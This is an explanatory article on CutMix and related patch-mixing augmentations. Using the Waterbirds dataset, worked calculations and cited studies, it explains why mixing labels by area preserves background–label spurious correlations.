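# CutMix and Related Patch-Mixing Augmentations: Their Effect on Spurious Correlations and Confounding Bias

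## Confounders, spurious correlations and shortcuts in image classification

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights on labelled pictures until the network's outputs agree with the labels. The usual method, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or standard training, lowers the average loss over the training set, where the loss on a picture measures how far the network's output is from the label. ERM does not correct for some kinds of picture being more common than others.

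Data augmentation adds variety to a training set without new photographs, by randomly flipping, rotating or cropping images or by combining several into one. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. The added variety usually helps a network classify new images that resemble the training images. Its effect is less clear when the label is correlated with an incidental feature. If nearly every photograph of a waterbird has water in the background, for instance, a network can score well by recognising water.

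### What the data contain and what the network learns

When classifying whether a bird is a waterbird, the bird's body is the *causal feature*, meaning the property of the image that determines the true label. The background is an *attribute*, a property that does not determine the label but may correlate with it in the data. A *spurious correlation* is a correlation between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation.

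Spurious correlations often have a common cause. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The hospital is a *confounder*, a common cause of the causal feature and an attribute, because it affects both how many of the scanned lungs show disease and whether the token appears on the scan.

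Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" more loosely to mean the token itself. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises keeping the word for its causal meaning. It also distinguishes two kinds of correlation that can lead to shortcuts, those that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) and those that sampling introduces (for example, when only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature).

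Definitions of spurious correlation differ on whether the correlation can be perfect. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, rule this out by requiring the attribute to occur with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. This seems right, since a perfect correlation is the hardest case for a classifier.

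Confounding arises from how the data were produced, but whether a network uses the resulting shortcut also depends on its training. Two networks trained on the same confounded pictures can differ greatly in how much they rely on the background, and a test on pictures with the same confounding can't distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on pictures in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. It easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated which shape was shown. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer on the original layout, so a high score there could not show which rule the network had learned.

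### Waterbirds

Researchers most often study the problem on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put together from two existing collections. They cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds went onto water and 95% of landbirds onto land. A *group* is the set of all images that share one combination of label and attribute, and Waterbirds has four. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the training counts:

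| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The landbirds on land and the waterbirds on water are *bias-aligned* examples, which follow the spurious correlation. The other 240 images are *bias-conflicting*.

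A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Always predicting "landbird" would give 76.8%, so using the background alone raises training accuracy by about 18 points.

Waterbirds places each bird on a background chosen according to its class, with a 95/5 split between matching and mismatched backgrounds. The correlation between class and background therefore comes directly from this rule, not from a confounder such as the hospital in a medical imaging dataset. The rule stands in for the habits of photographers and birds that would produce a similar correlation in a natural collection. Standard training has access only to the images and labels, which look much the same whether the correlation is constructed or natural.

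### Why networks favour simple cues

Networks rely on the background even though only the bird always predicts the label, partly because some cues are easier to learn than others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings where the cues disagreed. All three architectures relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Two relied on it so heavily that their accuracy on every other cue was one third, which is chance with three labels. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the reason is descriptive complexity: a colour rule is short to state, many more settings of the weights implement short rules than long ones, and training tends to find rules that many settings implement.

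Networks can ignore the harder cue completely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked a handwritten digit and a photograph of a car or truck into one image, so that either half was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect.

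Those experiments gave the competing cues equal predictive value, which real backgrounds and objects rarely have. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore separated a cue's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it), and found that networks can rely on a more available cue even when it is less predictive. On images drawn from Waterbirds, they held the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on bias-conflicting images fell further below accuracy on bias-aligned ones, and the gap was much larger than a statistically optimal classifier would show. Removing the background's colour or reducing its area raised accuracy on the conflicting images, so both colour and area contribute to a network's reliance on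 the background.

The number of images that share a pattern also affects how strongly a network relies on it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) split a network's output into components and showed that the error along component $i$ shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ the strength of the component. In the linear networks they analyse, patterns that belong to larger clusters of images have larger $\lambda_i$, so the network learns them sooner, and they keep more influence on its output after training ends. In a small non-linear network trained on Waterbirds, the strongest components responded to the background. Hermann and colleagues had proved that linear networks show no bias towards the more available cue. The two results are compatible, because Lim and colleagues trace the shortcut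 to the size of the majority and Hermann and colleagues to ease of extraction, and both are present in Waterbirds.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy into a formula. They treat learning as compression: a network behaves as if it chose the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost in bits,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

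where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description, $N$ the number of training images, and $D(p)$ the extra bits per image that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A colour rule has a small $L$ and a larger $D$, and a shape rule the reverse. The shape rule becomes cheaper once

$$N > \frac{L(\text{shape}) - L(\text{colour})}{D(\text{colour}) - D(\text{shape})}.$$

Networks should therefore rely on colour when they have little data and shift to shape as they get more. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points across their set-ups.

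In the Waterbirds training set, an image's label carries about 0.78 bits of uncertainty before anything is known about the image, and 0.24 bits once the background is known. A perfect bird rule can therefore save at most 0.24 bits per image over the background rule, or roughly 1,170 bits over the whole training set. If the bird rule takes more than 1,170 extra bits to describe, the background rule gives the shorter total description. This estimate is crude, because real networks blend cues instead of choosing one, and Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on other images makes complex rules easier to learn. But it shows how little the 240 conflicting images push the network toward the bird rule.

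Simplicity bias is not always harmful. In another of Marty and colleagues' experiments, the unreliable cue was a large set of watermarks that was tedious to memorise, and networks relied on digit shape until the dataset was large enough to make memorising the watermarks worthwhile. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms, reports a similar result for handwritten digits with a spurious pixel added. The algorithm with the stronger simplicity bias did better when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. The bias is harmful when a cue is simple, conspicuous and spurious, as a background colour usually is.

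### What average accuracy hides

Sagawa and colleagues split the birds of each class equally between land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets. *SwordBench* (2026) lists 642 waterbirds on water in the test set, half of the waterbirds there. The background-only rule would score 50% on this test set. However, Sagawa and colleagues report an average that weights each group by its share of the *training* set, to imitate a test on data like the training data. By that measure, the rule scores 95.0%.

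After standard training, their network reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, only 2.3 percentage points better than a rule that ignores the bird. The average could hardly have exposed the fault, because waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of it. A classifier that got every one of them wrong could still score 98.8%.

*Worst-group accuracy*, which *SAGE* (2026) defines as the lowest test accuracy across all label–attribute groups, reveals failures that the average hides. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The network with the 97.3% average had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, so it had learned something about birds, though far less than its average suggested. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it did not learn a rule from these exceptions that carried over to new ones.

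Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ greatly. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, average accuracy fell to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy to 6.7%.

Accuracies from different papers are not always directly comparable. Roder and Schweighofer report a lower average accuracy (93.6%) and a higher worst-group accuracy (74.9%) for standard training, but they do not reweight the average, so the bias-conflicting half of the test set counts in full. Worst-group accuracy for standard training also depends on when training stops and on other settings, so a gain of a few points over another paper's baseline is weak evidence that a method is better.

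The measure requires someone to choose the attribute and label it on every test image, so it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. It is also noisy for small groups, which is why Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set. With 642 waterbirds on land, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 2 points. If the test set had kept the 95/5 split, only about 64 of its waterbirds would have been on land, and the standard error would have been about 6 points.

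Large general-purpose models also have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them on Waterbirds without training them on it. CLIP, which matches images with text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, and Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% even when instructed to ignore the background. Some of the errors may simply be due to the difficulty of the task, since CLIP classified only 60.0% of all images correctly.

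### Two routes to a remedy

A remedy can change the data, so that the attribute no longer goes with the label, or it can keep the data and change what the training algorithm minimises. (Surveys draw finer divisions. Ye and colleagues, for instance, give methods that reshape a network's internal representation a class of their own.)

The best-known change of objective is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks. Standard training minimises the average loss, while group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

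$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\hat P_g$ for the training images $x$ of group $g$ with their labels $y$, and $\ell$ for the loss. With ordinary settings it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only to 76.9%. A large network can fit every training image, and once it has done so no group has any loss left to correct. A strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the perfect fit, brought the figure to 84.6%. A later comparison in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) credits group DRO with 91.6%, and with 92.3% a method called DFR, which retrains only the network's last layer on group-balanced data.

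These methods require group labels and images from every group, because reweighting cannot help a group with no images. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 bias-conflicting images from the training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6% for Group DRO and 15.1% for DFR, both below the 33.4% of standard training. Representation methods may avoid this problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that makes image-and-text models insensitive to backgrounds, which kept worst-group accuracy above 90% even with a perfect correlation in the training data.

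The simplest way to change the data is to choose different training images. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of how to select small training subsets, random subsets of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, while random subsets with a larger share of bias-conflicting images gave 63.7%. The choice of images within each group also matters. With the same group proportions as in those second subsets, picking the difficult examples of each group gave 52.2% and picking the easy ones gave 64.0%.

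Augmentation is also part of the data route, and unlike selection, it can make pictures that the collection lacks. A *background swap*, which puts an object on another image's background and keeps the object's label, can add waterbirds in forests to a collection that has none. Many augmentations do not create new combinations of object and background. Mirroring a picture of a waterbird on a lake gives another waterbird on a lake, so a training set full of mirrored copies has the same 95% correlation as before. An augmentation weakens the correlation only if attribute and label occur together less often in the pictures it produces than in the originals.

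## How CutMix makes a training image and its label

*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) builds its patch-pasting method from two earlier augmentations. It removes a region of the image, as Cutout does, and combines two images and their labels, as mixup does.

### Cutout and mixup

*Cutout* sets a square of the image to zero and leaves the label unchanged. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) centre a square of fixed size on a random pixel, chosen anew each time the image is used in training. The square can extend past the image's border, which DeVries and Taylor found critical to good accuracy, probably because the network needs some examples in which most of the image is visible.

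DeVries and Taylor were motivated by occlusion, since other things often hide part of an object in real photographs. A network that trains on partly hidden objects can't rely on one conspicuous part, so it has to use more of the image. This can mean more of the object, but they refer to the full image *context*, which includes the background.

*mixup* blends two whole images like a double exposure, and blends their labels in the same proportion. A label here is a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 for the image's class and a 0 for every other class. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, combine images $x_i, x_j$ and labels $y_i, y_j$ as

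$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

The result $\tilde y$ is a *soft label*, which divides its weight among classes, such as 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The *mixing weight* $\lambda$ is the share that comes from the first image. It is drawn at random between 0 and 1 from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, all values are equally likely. A small $\alpha$ makes values near 0 and 1 more likely, so most images are almost unmixed.

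Zhang and colleagues wanted the network's output to change steadily from one class to the other between training examples. They argue that this reduces erratic predictions, and they found that it makes wrong labels harder to memorise. Blending only images of the same class did not produce the gains in accuracy.

Yun and colleagues saw a drawback in each method. Cutout fills part of the image with pixels that carry no information. mixup uses all the pixels, but its blended images look unnatural and make it unclear which object is where. The table shows what each method does to a landbird (image A) when the partner is a waterbird (image B) and the mixing weight is 0.75. Cutout uses no partner, and its square covers a quarter of the image.

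| Method | Pixels | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | A, with a quarter of the image blank | landbird 1 |
| mixup | 75% A and 25% B at every pixel | landbird 0.75, waterbird 0.25 |
| CutMix | A outside the box, B inside it | landbird 0.75, waterbird 0.25 |

For this reason, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) class mixup as global mixing and CutMix as local mixing in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*. An earlier method, RICAP, also divides the label by area. It fits crops of four images together into one picture and weights the four labels by the area of each crop (*Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs*, 2018).

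### The algorithm step by step

CutMix works on a batch, the set of images that a network processes before each weight update. It pastes a patch from image B into image A, where both images are $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high.

1. **Draw a partner.** Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that each image A meets a random image B. The draw ignores class and background, and B may belong to the same class as A.
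2. **Draw the mixing weight** $\lambda$ from Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$. Yun and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$.
3. **Draw a box.** Its centre is equally likely to fall anywhere in the image, and its sides are
$$r_w = W\sqrt{1-\lambda}, \qquad r_h = H\sqrt{1-\lambda}.$$
The square roots make the area of the box a share $1-\lambda$ of the image.
4. **Clip the box** where it crosses the border. Call the remaining sides $w$ and $h$.
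5. **Paste.** Replace the pixels of A inside the box with the pixels of B from the same position. With a mask $M$ that is 0 inside the box and 1 outside, and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication,
$$\tilde x = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B .$$
6. **Recompute the mixing weight** from the area that B really covers:
$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{w\,h}{W\,H}.$$
7. **Mix the labels:** $\tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$.
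8. **Compute the loss.** If the network gives probability $p_A$ to the class of A and $p_B$ to the class of B, the cross-entropy loss is
$$\ell = -\lambda \log p_A - (1-\lambda)\log p_B .$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is always the weight of A, the image that receives the patch. When $\lambda$ is 0.8, A supplies 80% of the mixed image and 80% of its label. *OA-CutMix* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), a study of CutMix's labels, uses the same convention.

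The pseudo-code of Yun and colleagues uses one $\lambda$ and one box for the whole batch, so every image has the same rectangle replaced. (The pseudo-code also mistakenly leaves out the factors $W$ and $H$ in step 3, but the equation in their main text includes them.) Their released code, the *Official Pytorch implementation of CutMix regularizer* (2019), applies CutMix to about half the batches on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and to every batch on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

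### A worked example

Suppose image A shows a landbird and image B a waterbird, both images are 224 by 224 pixels, and the draw gives $\lambda = 0.75$. Each side of the box is then $224 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 112$ pixels, so the box covers 12,544 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or a quarter.

Let the centre fall 180 pixels from the left and 90 from the top. The box then runs from 124 to 236 horizontally and from 34 to 146 vertically. Since the image ends at 224, clipping removes a strip 12 pixels wide and leaves a box of $100 \times 112 = 11{,}200$ pixels. The mixed image has 38,976 pixels from A and 11,200 from B, so the recomputed weight is

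$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{11{,}200}{50{,}176} \approx 0.777,$$

and the label is 0.777 landbird and 0.223 waterbird.

If the network gives this image a probability of 0.99 for landbird and 0.01 for waterbird, its loss is about 1.04. The loss is lowest, at about 0.53, when the probabilities equal the label. On an unmixed landbird image, the same output would give a loss of only 0.01. Training on mixed images therefore pushes the network to assign probability to both classes, in proportion to their areas.

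Most boxes cross the image's border and need clipping. Before clipping, the box's side is $s = \sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the image's side. The box fits inside the image with probability $(1-s)^2$, and its expected area after clipping is $(s - s^2/4)^2$ of the image. Averaged over a uniform draw of $\lambda$, five boxes in six cross the border, and the patch covers about 32% of the image. Without the correction in step 6, the label would give the patch a weight of 50% on average. MMPretrain, a library of image-classification code, has a setting for this correction that is on by default.

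Even when the label uses the correct patch area, it can be wrong about what is visible, because a patch that contains only background still adds weight to the class of its source image (a *ghost label*).

### What the method was meant to achieve

A network can often identify an animal from its head alone, and standard training does little to make it learn the rest. Yun and colleagues wanted networks to use less distinctive parts too, such as a person's legs. When the box covers the head of A's animal, the network has to recognise the animal from what remains. It also has to recognise B's animal from a fragment, which Cutout does not require. The removed region is filled with part of another photograph, so its pixels are still useful for training.

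They also expected better *localisation*, which means finding where in the image the object is. In weakly supervised localisation, the network trains on class labels alone, without boxes or outlines marking the object's position. Researchers then read the position from a *class activation map*, which shows how strongly each region of the image supports a given class. If a network responds only to the head, its map will miss the body.

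Yun and colleagues combined images of a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle and drew the map for each breed, to show that a mixed image contains two recognisable objects. The maps picked out the correct dogs in the CutMix image but were muddled in the mixup image. However, the maps came from a standard pretrained network, so they are evidence about the mixed images but only weak evidence of what a network learns by training on them.

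None of these aims concerns correlations between labels and attributes. CutMix was a response to networks that use too little of the object. On Waterbirds, the problem is that networks use the background. A method that makes a network use more of the image could in principle make it use either more of the bird or more of the background.

### The original results

Yun and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet using ResNet-50, a standard network, and on CIFAR-100 using a larger one, PyramidNet-200. They tested localisation on ImageNet and CUB, the collection of bird photographs that the birds in Waterbirds come from.

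| Training (results from Yun and colleagues) | ImageNet error | CIFAR-100 error | Localisation accuracy, CUB | Localisation accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.68% | 16.45% | 49.41% | 46.30% |
| Cutout | 22.93% | 16.53% | 52.78% | 46.69% |
| mixup | 22.58% | 15.63% | 49.30% | 45.84% |
| CutMix | 21.40% | 14.47% | 54.81% | 47.25% |

The gain of 2.28 points on ImageNet was larger than the gain from replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many weights. The figures for all four methods are the best each reached during training, so they are slightly optimistic.

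On CIFAR-100, CutMix's gain over standard training depended on both the label and the position of the box. The gain fell from 1.98 points to 0.56 when the mixed image received only the label of whichever source covered more area, and to 1.28 with a fixed half-and-half label. Drawing the box's centre mostly from the middle of the image reduced the gain to 0.50.

The localisation results have not held up as well. The usual measure counts an answer as correct only if the network also names the right class, so better classification raises the score by itself. The measure also depends on the threshold used to turn a map into a box. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues, including several of CutMix's inventors, repeated the comparison with equal tuning for every method. By the old measure, ResNet-50 on CUB scored 56.1% without CutMix and 54.5%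 with it, although CutMix still led on two other architectures. On measures that score only location and do not depend on a fixed threshold, CutMix averaged 0.5 points below the plain baseline across three datasets. A good deal of the original advantage probably came from a poorly tuned baseline.

Choe and colleagues also explain why localisation from class labels can fail however well a network is trained, and their explanation involves backgrounds. Suppose a network has learned exactly how probable "duck" is given each kind of patch. Duck photographs often show much more water than feet, so it is possible that

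$$p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water}) > p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet}).$$

Any threshold low enough to include the feet then includes the water too. To fix this, they suggest changing the data, for example by adding pictures of lakes without ducks, which lowers the probability of "duck" given water.

Yun and colleagues also tested robustness to blanked-out regions, noise designed to mislead the network, and images from unfamiliar datasets. CutMix improved on standard training in all of these tests. However, none of them changed which backgrounds appeared with which classes, so a network could do well on all of them and still identify waterbirds by the water in the background.

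### Use in 2025 and 2026

CutMix is now routine in training image classifiers. Nauen and colleagues call it the de facto standard among mixing augmentations, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes it as a built-in function (*How to use CutMix and MixUp*).

CutMix is especially common in recipes for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate. A typical ImageNet recipe applies either mixup with $\alpha = 0.8$ or CutMix with $\alpha = 1$ to each batch, with equal probability. *TreemapMix* (2026) uses this combination as a baseline, and *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) adopts it from the training protocol of Swin, an earlier transformer. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), a study of data selection, uses the same values of $\alpha$, as does *What Does Attention Transfer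 Transfer?* (2026), which describes its set-up as standard. *Procedural Core* (2026) also includes both methods in its ImageNet training. Recipes for smaller datasets vary more. For example, *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) applies CutMix with probability 0.6 and doesn't use mixup.

In a recent comparison, Nauen and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch on three datasets and averaged the six accuracies. The average was 61.7% without mixing, 67.7% with mixup and 74.0% with CutMix. CutMix helped two ResNets less, raising their accuracy from 72.1% to 75.3%. For both kinds of network, combining mixup and CutMix, as many recipes do, was worse on average than using CutMix alone.

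Not all current training uses CutMix. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applies CutMix and mixup when training one large network and the smaller network that learns from it, but leaves CutMix out for all its other models. Self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, often rely on other augmentations. For example, the DINOv3 recipe in *Growing to See* (2026) lists crops, flips, blur and colour changes, but no image mixing. In *S²-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) object that CutMix combines random pairs of images, which can lose the regions that matter most for recognition, but they still include it among the mixing methods that their training picks from at random.

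## Why a mixed image still carries the background colour

CutMix preserves the link between background and label because it moves labels along with backgrounds, even though it chooses each patch without regard to what either image shows. When a patch of lake from a waterbird photograph covers forest in a landbird photograph, the mixed image's label gains some "waterbird" and loses the same amount of "landbird", in proportion to the patch's area. The background therefore predicts the labels of the mixed images as well as it predicted the original labels.

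A short calculation makes this precise. It is an illustration with made-up data, not a published result.

### The correlation before and after mixing

Suppose every bird picture has a plain blue or green background, and the colour fills the frame evenly. Let $Y = 1$ for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let $A = 1$ for blue and 0 for green. Half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are blue, and $Y$ and $A$ agree in 95% of the pictures.

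The *covariance* of $Y$ and $A$ measures how strongly they vary together. Both equal 1 in 47.5% of the pictures, so

$$\text{Cov}(Y,A) = E[YA] - E[Y]\,E[A] = 0.475 - 0.25 = 0.225 .$$

Each variable has a variance of 0.25. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation, $0.225/0.25 = 0.90$.

Now mix two randomly chosen pictures with mixing weight $\lambda$. The soft label and the blue share of the mixed image are

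$$\tilde Y = \lambda Y_1 + (1-\lambda)Y_2, \qquad \tilde A = \lambda A_1 + (1-\lambda)A_2 .$$

Because the pair is random, the label of one picture has no correlation with the colour of the other. Only the two terms that pair a picture's label with its own colour contribute to the covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(\tilde Y,\tilde A) = E[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2] \times 0.225 .$$

The variances of $\tilde Y$ and $\tilde A$ shrink by the same factor, for the same reason. If all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely, the factor is $1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3$. The covariance falls to 0.150 and each variance to 0.167, so the correlation is still $0.150/0.167 = 0.90$.

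The factor cancels whatever its value, so the result does not depend on how CutMix draws $\lambda$. Clipping boxes at the border changes the factor from 0.67 to 0.64, but the correlation stays at 0.90. Applying CutMix to only half the batches also leaves it at 0.90. Mixup gives the same correlation because blending two plain backgrounds mixes their colours in the same proportion as the labels.

CutMix can preserve the correlation between class and background even when the classes are unbalanced. In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation between bird type and background type is 0.87, and it would still be 0.87 after CutMix if each background filled its frame.

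Mixing spreads the counterexamples across more images. In the original data, 5% of the images are bias-conflicting. Among the mixed images, 9.75% contain at least one bias-conflicting source, but most of these also contain a bias-aligned one, which weakens the contradiction between background and label. Using the blue share of an image as the predicted probability of "waterbird" gives an average error of 5.00 percentage points on the original images and 4.94 on the mixed ones.

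These figures describe the training data, not what a network learns from it. The shortcut predicts the labels as well after mixing as before, so training on the mixed labels adds no new pressure against using it.

### Three label rules compared

The correlation between background colour and label survives because CutMix mixes both in proportion to area. How well it survives therefore depends on the label rule.

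If the mixed image keeps the whole label of the picture that receives the patch, the covariance between label and colour is $E[\lambda] \times 0.225 = 0.1125$. The label's variance is 0.25 and the colour's is 0.167, so the correlation falls to 0.55. With clipped boxes, the receiving picture keeps 68% of the frame on average, and the correlation is 0.77.

The rule also weakens the link between the label and the bird. If the patch covers most of the frame, the label still names a bird that may be almost completely hidden. The table compares the correlations, assuming that $\lambda$ is uniform, boxes are not clipped, and the bird's features are also spread evenly over the frame.

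| Training images | Label and background colour | Label and bird |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Patch pasted, label mixed by area (CutMix) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Patch pasted, receiving picture's label kept | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Whole background replaced at random, bird's label kept | 0 | 1.00 |

If a mixed image keeps the receiving picture's label, the label's correlations with the bird and the background weaken by the same proportion, so the background remains 90% as informative as the bird. Only a background swap separates the bird from the background, because it draws the new background at random, so its colour carries no information about the label. Roder and Schweighofer's method is based on this kind of random recombination. If half the training images have swapped backgrounds, the correlation between background colour and label is 0.45.

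One formula covers all these cases. Let $\ell$ be the first picture's weight in the label, and $\kappa$ its share of the visible background. If neither depends on the class or the colour, the correlation after mixing is

$$0.90 \times \frac{E[\ell\kappa + (1-\ell)(1-\kappa)]}{\sqrt{E[\ell^2+(1-\ell)^2]\; E[\kappa^2+(1-\kappa)^2]}} .$$

The fraction equals 1 when $\ell$ and $\kappa$ are equal in every mixed image, and is below 1 otherwise. CutMix sets $\ell$ to the first picture's share of the area. When the colour fills the frame evenly, this is also the first picture's share of the background, so no other label rule of this kind would preserve more of the correlation.

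The two alternative label rules that Yun and colleagues tested would not remove the correlation either. In this example, giving the whole label to the picture that covers more area would lower the correlation to 0.83, and always splitting the label equally would lower it to 0.78.

The calculation also assumes that CutMix pairs pictures at random. If an algorithm chose pairs by their class or background, one picture's label could correlate with the other's colour, and the cross terms would no longer be zero.

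### When the colour fills only part of the frame

Real backgrounds surround an object, so a patch's share of the frame can differ from its share of the background. Suppose every bird occupies a central square half as wide and half as high as the frame. The bird then covers a quarter of the picture and the background three quarters. The first picture's label weight is an average of two shares:

$$\lambda = \tfrac{3}{4}\,(\text{its share of the visible background}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{its share of the visible bird area}).$$

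The receiving picture's label weight is therefore always three times closer to its share of the visible background than to its share of the visible bird area. In the worked example, the clipped box measures 100 by 112 pixels and contains 7,240 pixels of background and 3,960 of bird. The receiving picture supplies 81% of the visible background and 68% of the visible bird area, and its label weight is 0.78.

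Averaged over all the boxes CutMix can draw, the label's correlation with the background colour is 0.89, compared with 0.90 in the original pictures. Its correlation with the visible bird area falls from 1.00 to 0.94, so the bird's lead over the background shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.05. A network could predict the label more accurately by recognising both birds and finding the edges of the box, which would let it work out the areas, but estimating how much of the picture is blue is simpler and gives nearly the same answer.

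The result changes more if the colour cue is small. Suppose the only coloured thing in each picture is a tiny spot, always in the same place. A mixed image then shows the spot from only one of the two pictures, while the label is still split between both. If each picture's spot appears with a probability equal to that picture's label weight, the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.73. The correlation therefore stays almost as strong only for attributes that cover much of the frame, as backgrounds usually do.

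Colour can also belong to the object. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) made images of handwritten digits in which the label, digit colour and background colour appeared in a fixed combination 95% of the time. They point out that any patch of a CutMix image keeps the combination of shape and colours from its source, so a rectangle cut from a white "1" on green still shows part of a white "1" on green. From looking at the mixed images, they conclude that digit colour and shape remain spuriously correlated.

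### Label weight without an object

The worst case for the bird rule is a patch that contains no bird. Suppose CutMix pastes a piece of plain blue from a waterbird picture over a quarter of a landbird picture, without covering any of the landbird. The label becomes 0.75 landbird and 0.25 waterbird, although no waterbird is visible.

A network that measures colour would output 0.75 for "landbird" and 0.25 for "waterbird", for a loss of 0.56, the lowest this label allows. A network that looks only at the bird might give "landbird" a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 1.16. That output correctly identifies the bird, but the training algorithm will still change the network's weights to make "waterbird" more probable. Only the blue patch distinguishes the image from an ordinary landbird picture, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to treat blue as evidence for a waterbird. In the example data,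 95% of background-only patches from waterbird pictures are blue, so nearly all of them reinforce this association.

Researchers noticed the problem soon after CutMix appeared. *Attentive CutMix* (Walawalkar, Shen and colleagues, 2020) observed that CutMix can paste an unimportant piece of one image's background onto the background of another. The label still includes the source image's class, so the network learns to associate that background with the class. The paper considered this a limit on CutMix's accuracy gains, not a source of bias. *ResizeMix* (Qin, Fang and colleagues, 2020) called the same fault "label misallocation". *TransMix* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) argued more generally that background pixels should count less towards the label than object pixels.

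Nauen and colleagues measured how closely CutMix labels match the visible objects in mixed ImageNet images. They used SAM3, a model that outlines named objects, to mark the labelled object in each training image. For each mixed image, they compared the CutMix label with each source's share of the visible object pixels. The two differed by 21.5 percentage points on average, and their correlation was only 0.587. Often one source supplied nearly all the visible object pixels while the label still gave the other considerable weight.

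In 17% of the mixed images, one source contributed no visible object at all but still received label weight.

| Source without a visible object | Share of mixed images | Average label weight of that source |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted image (the patch holds only background) | 13.3% | 15.3% |
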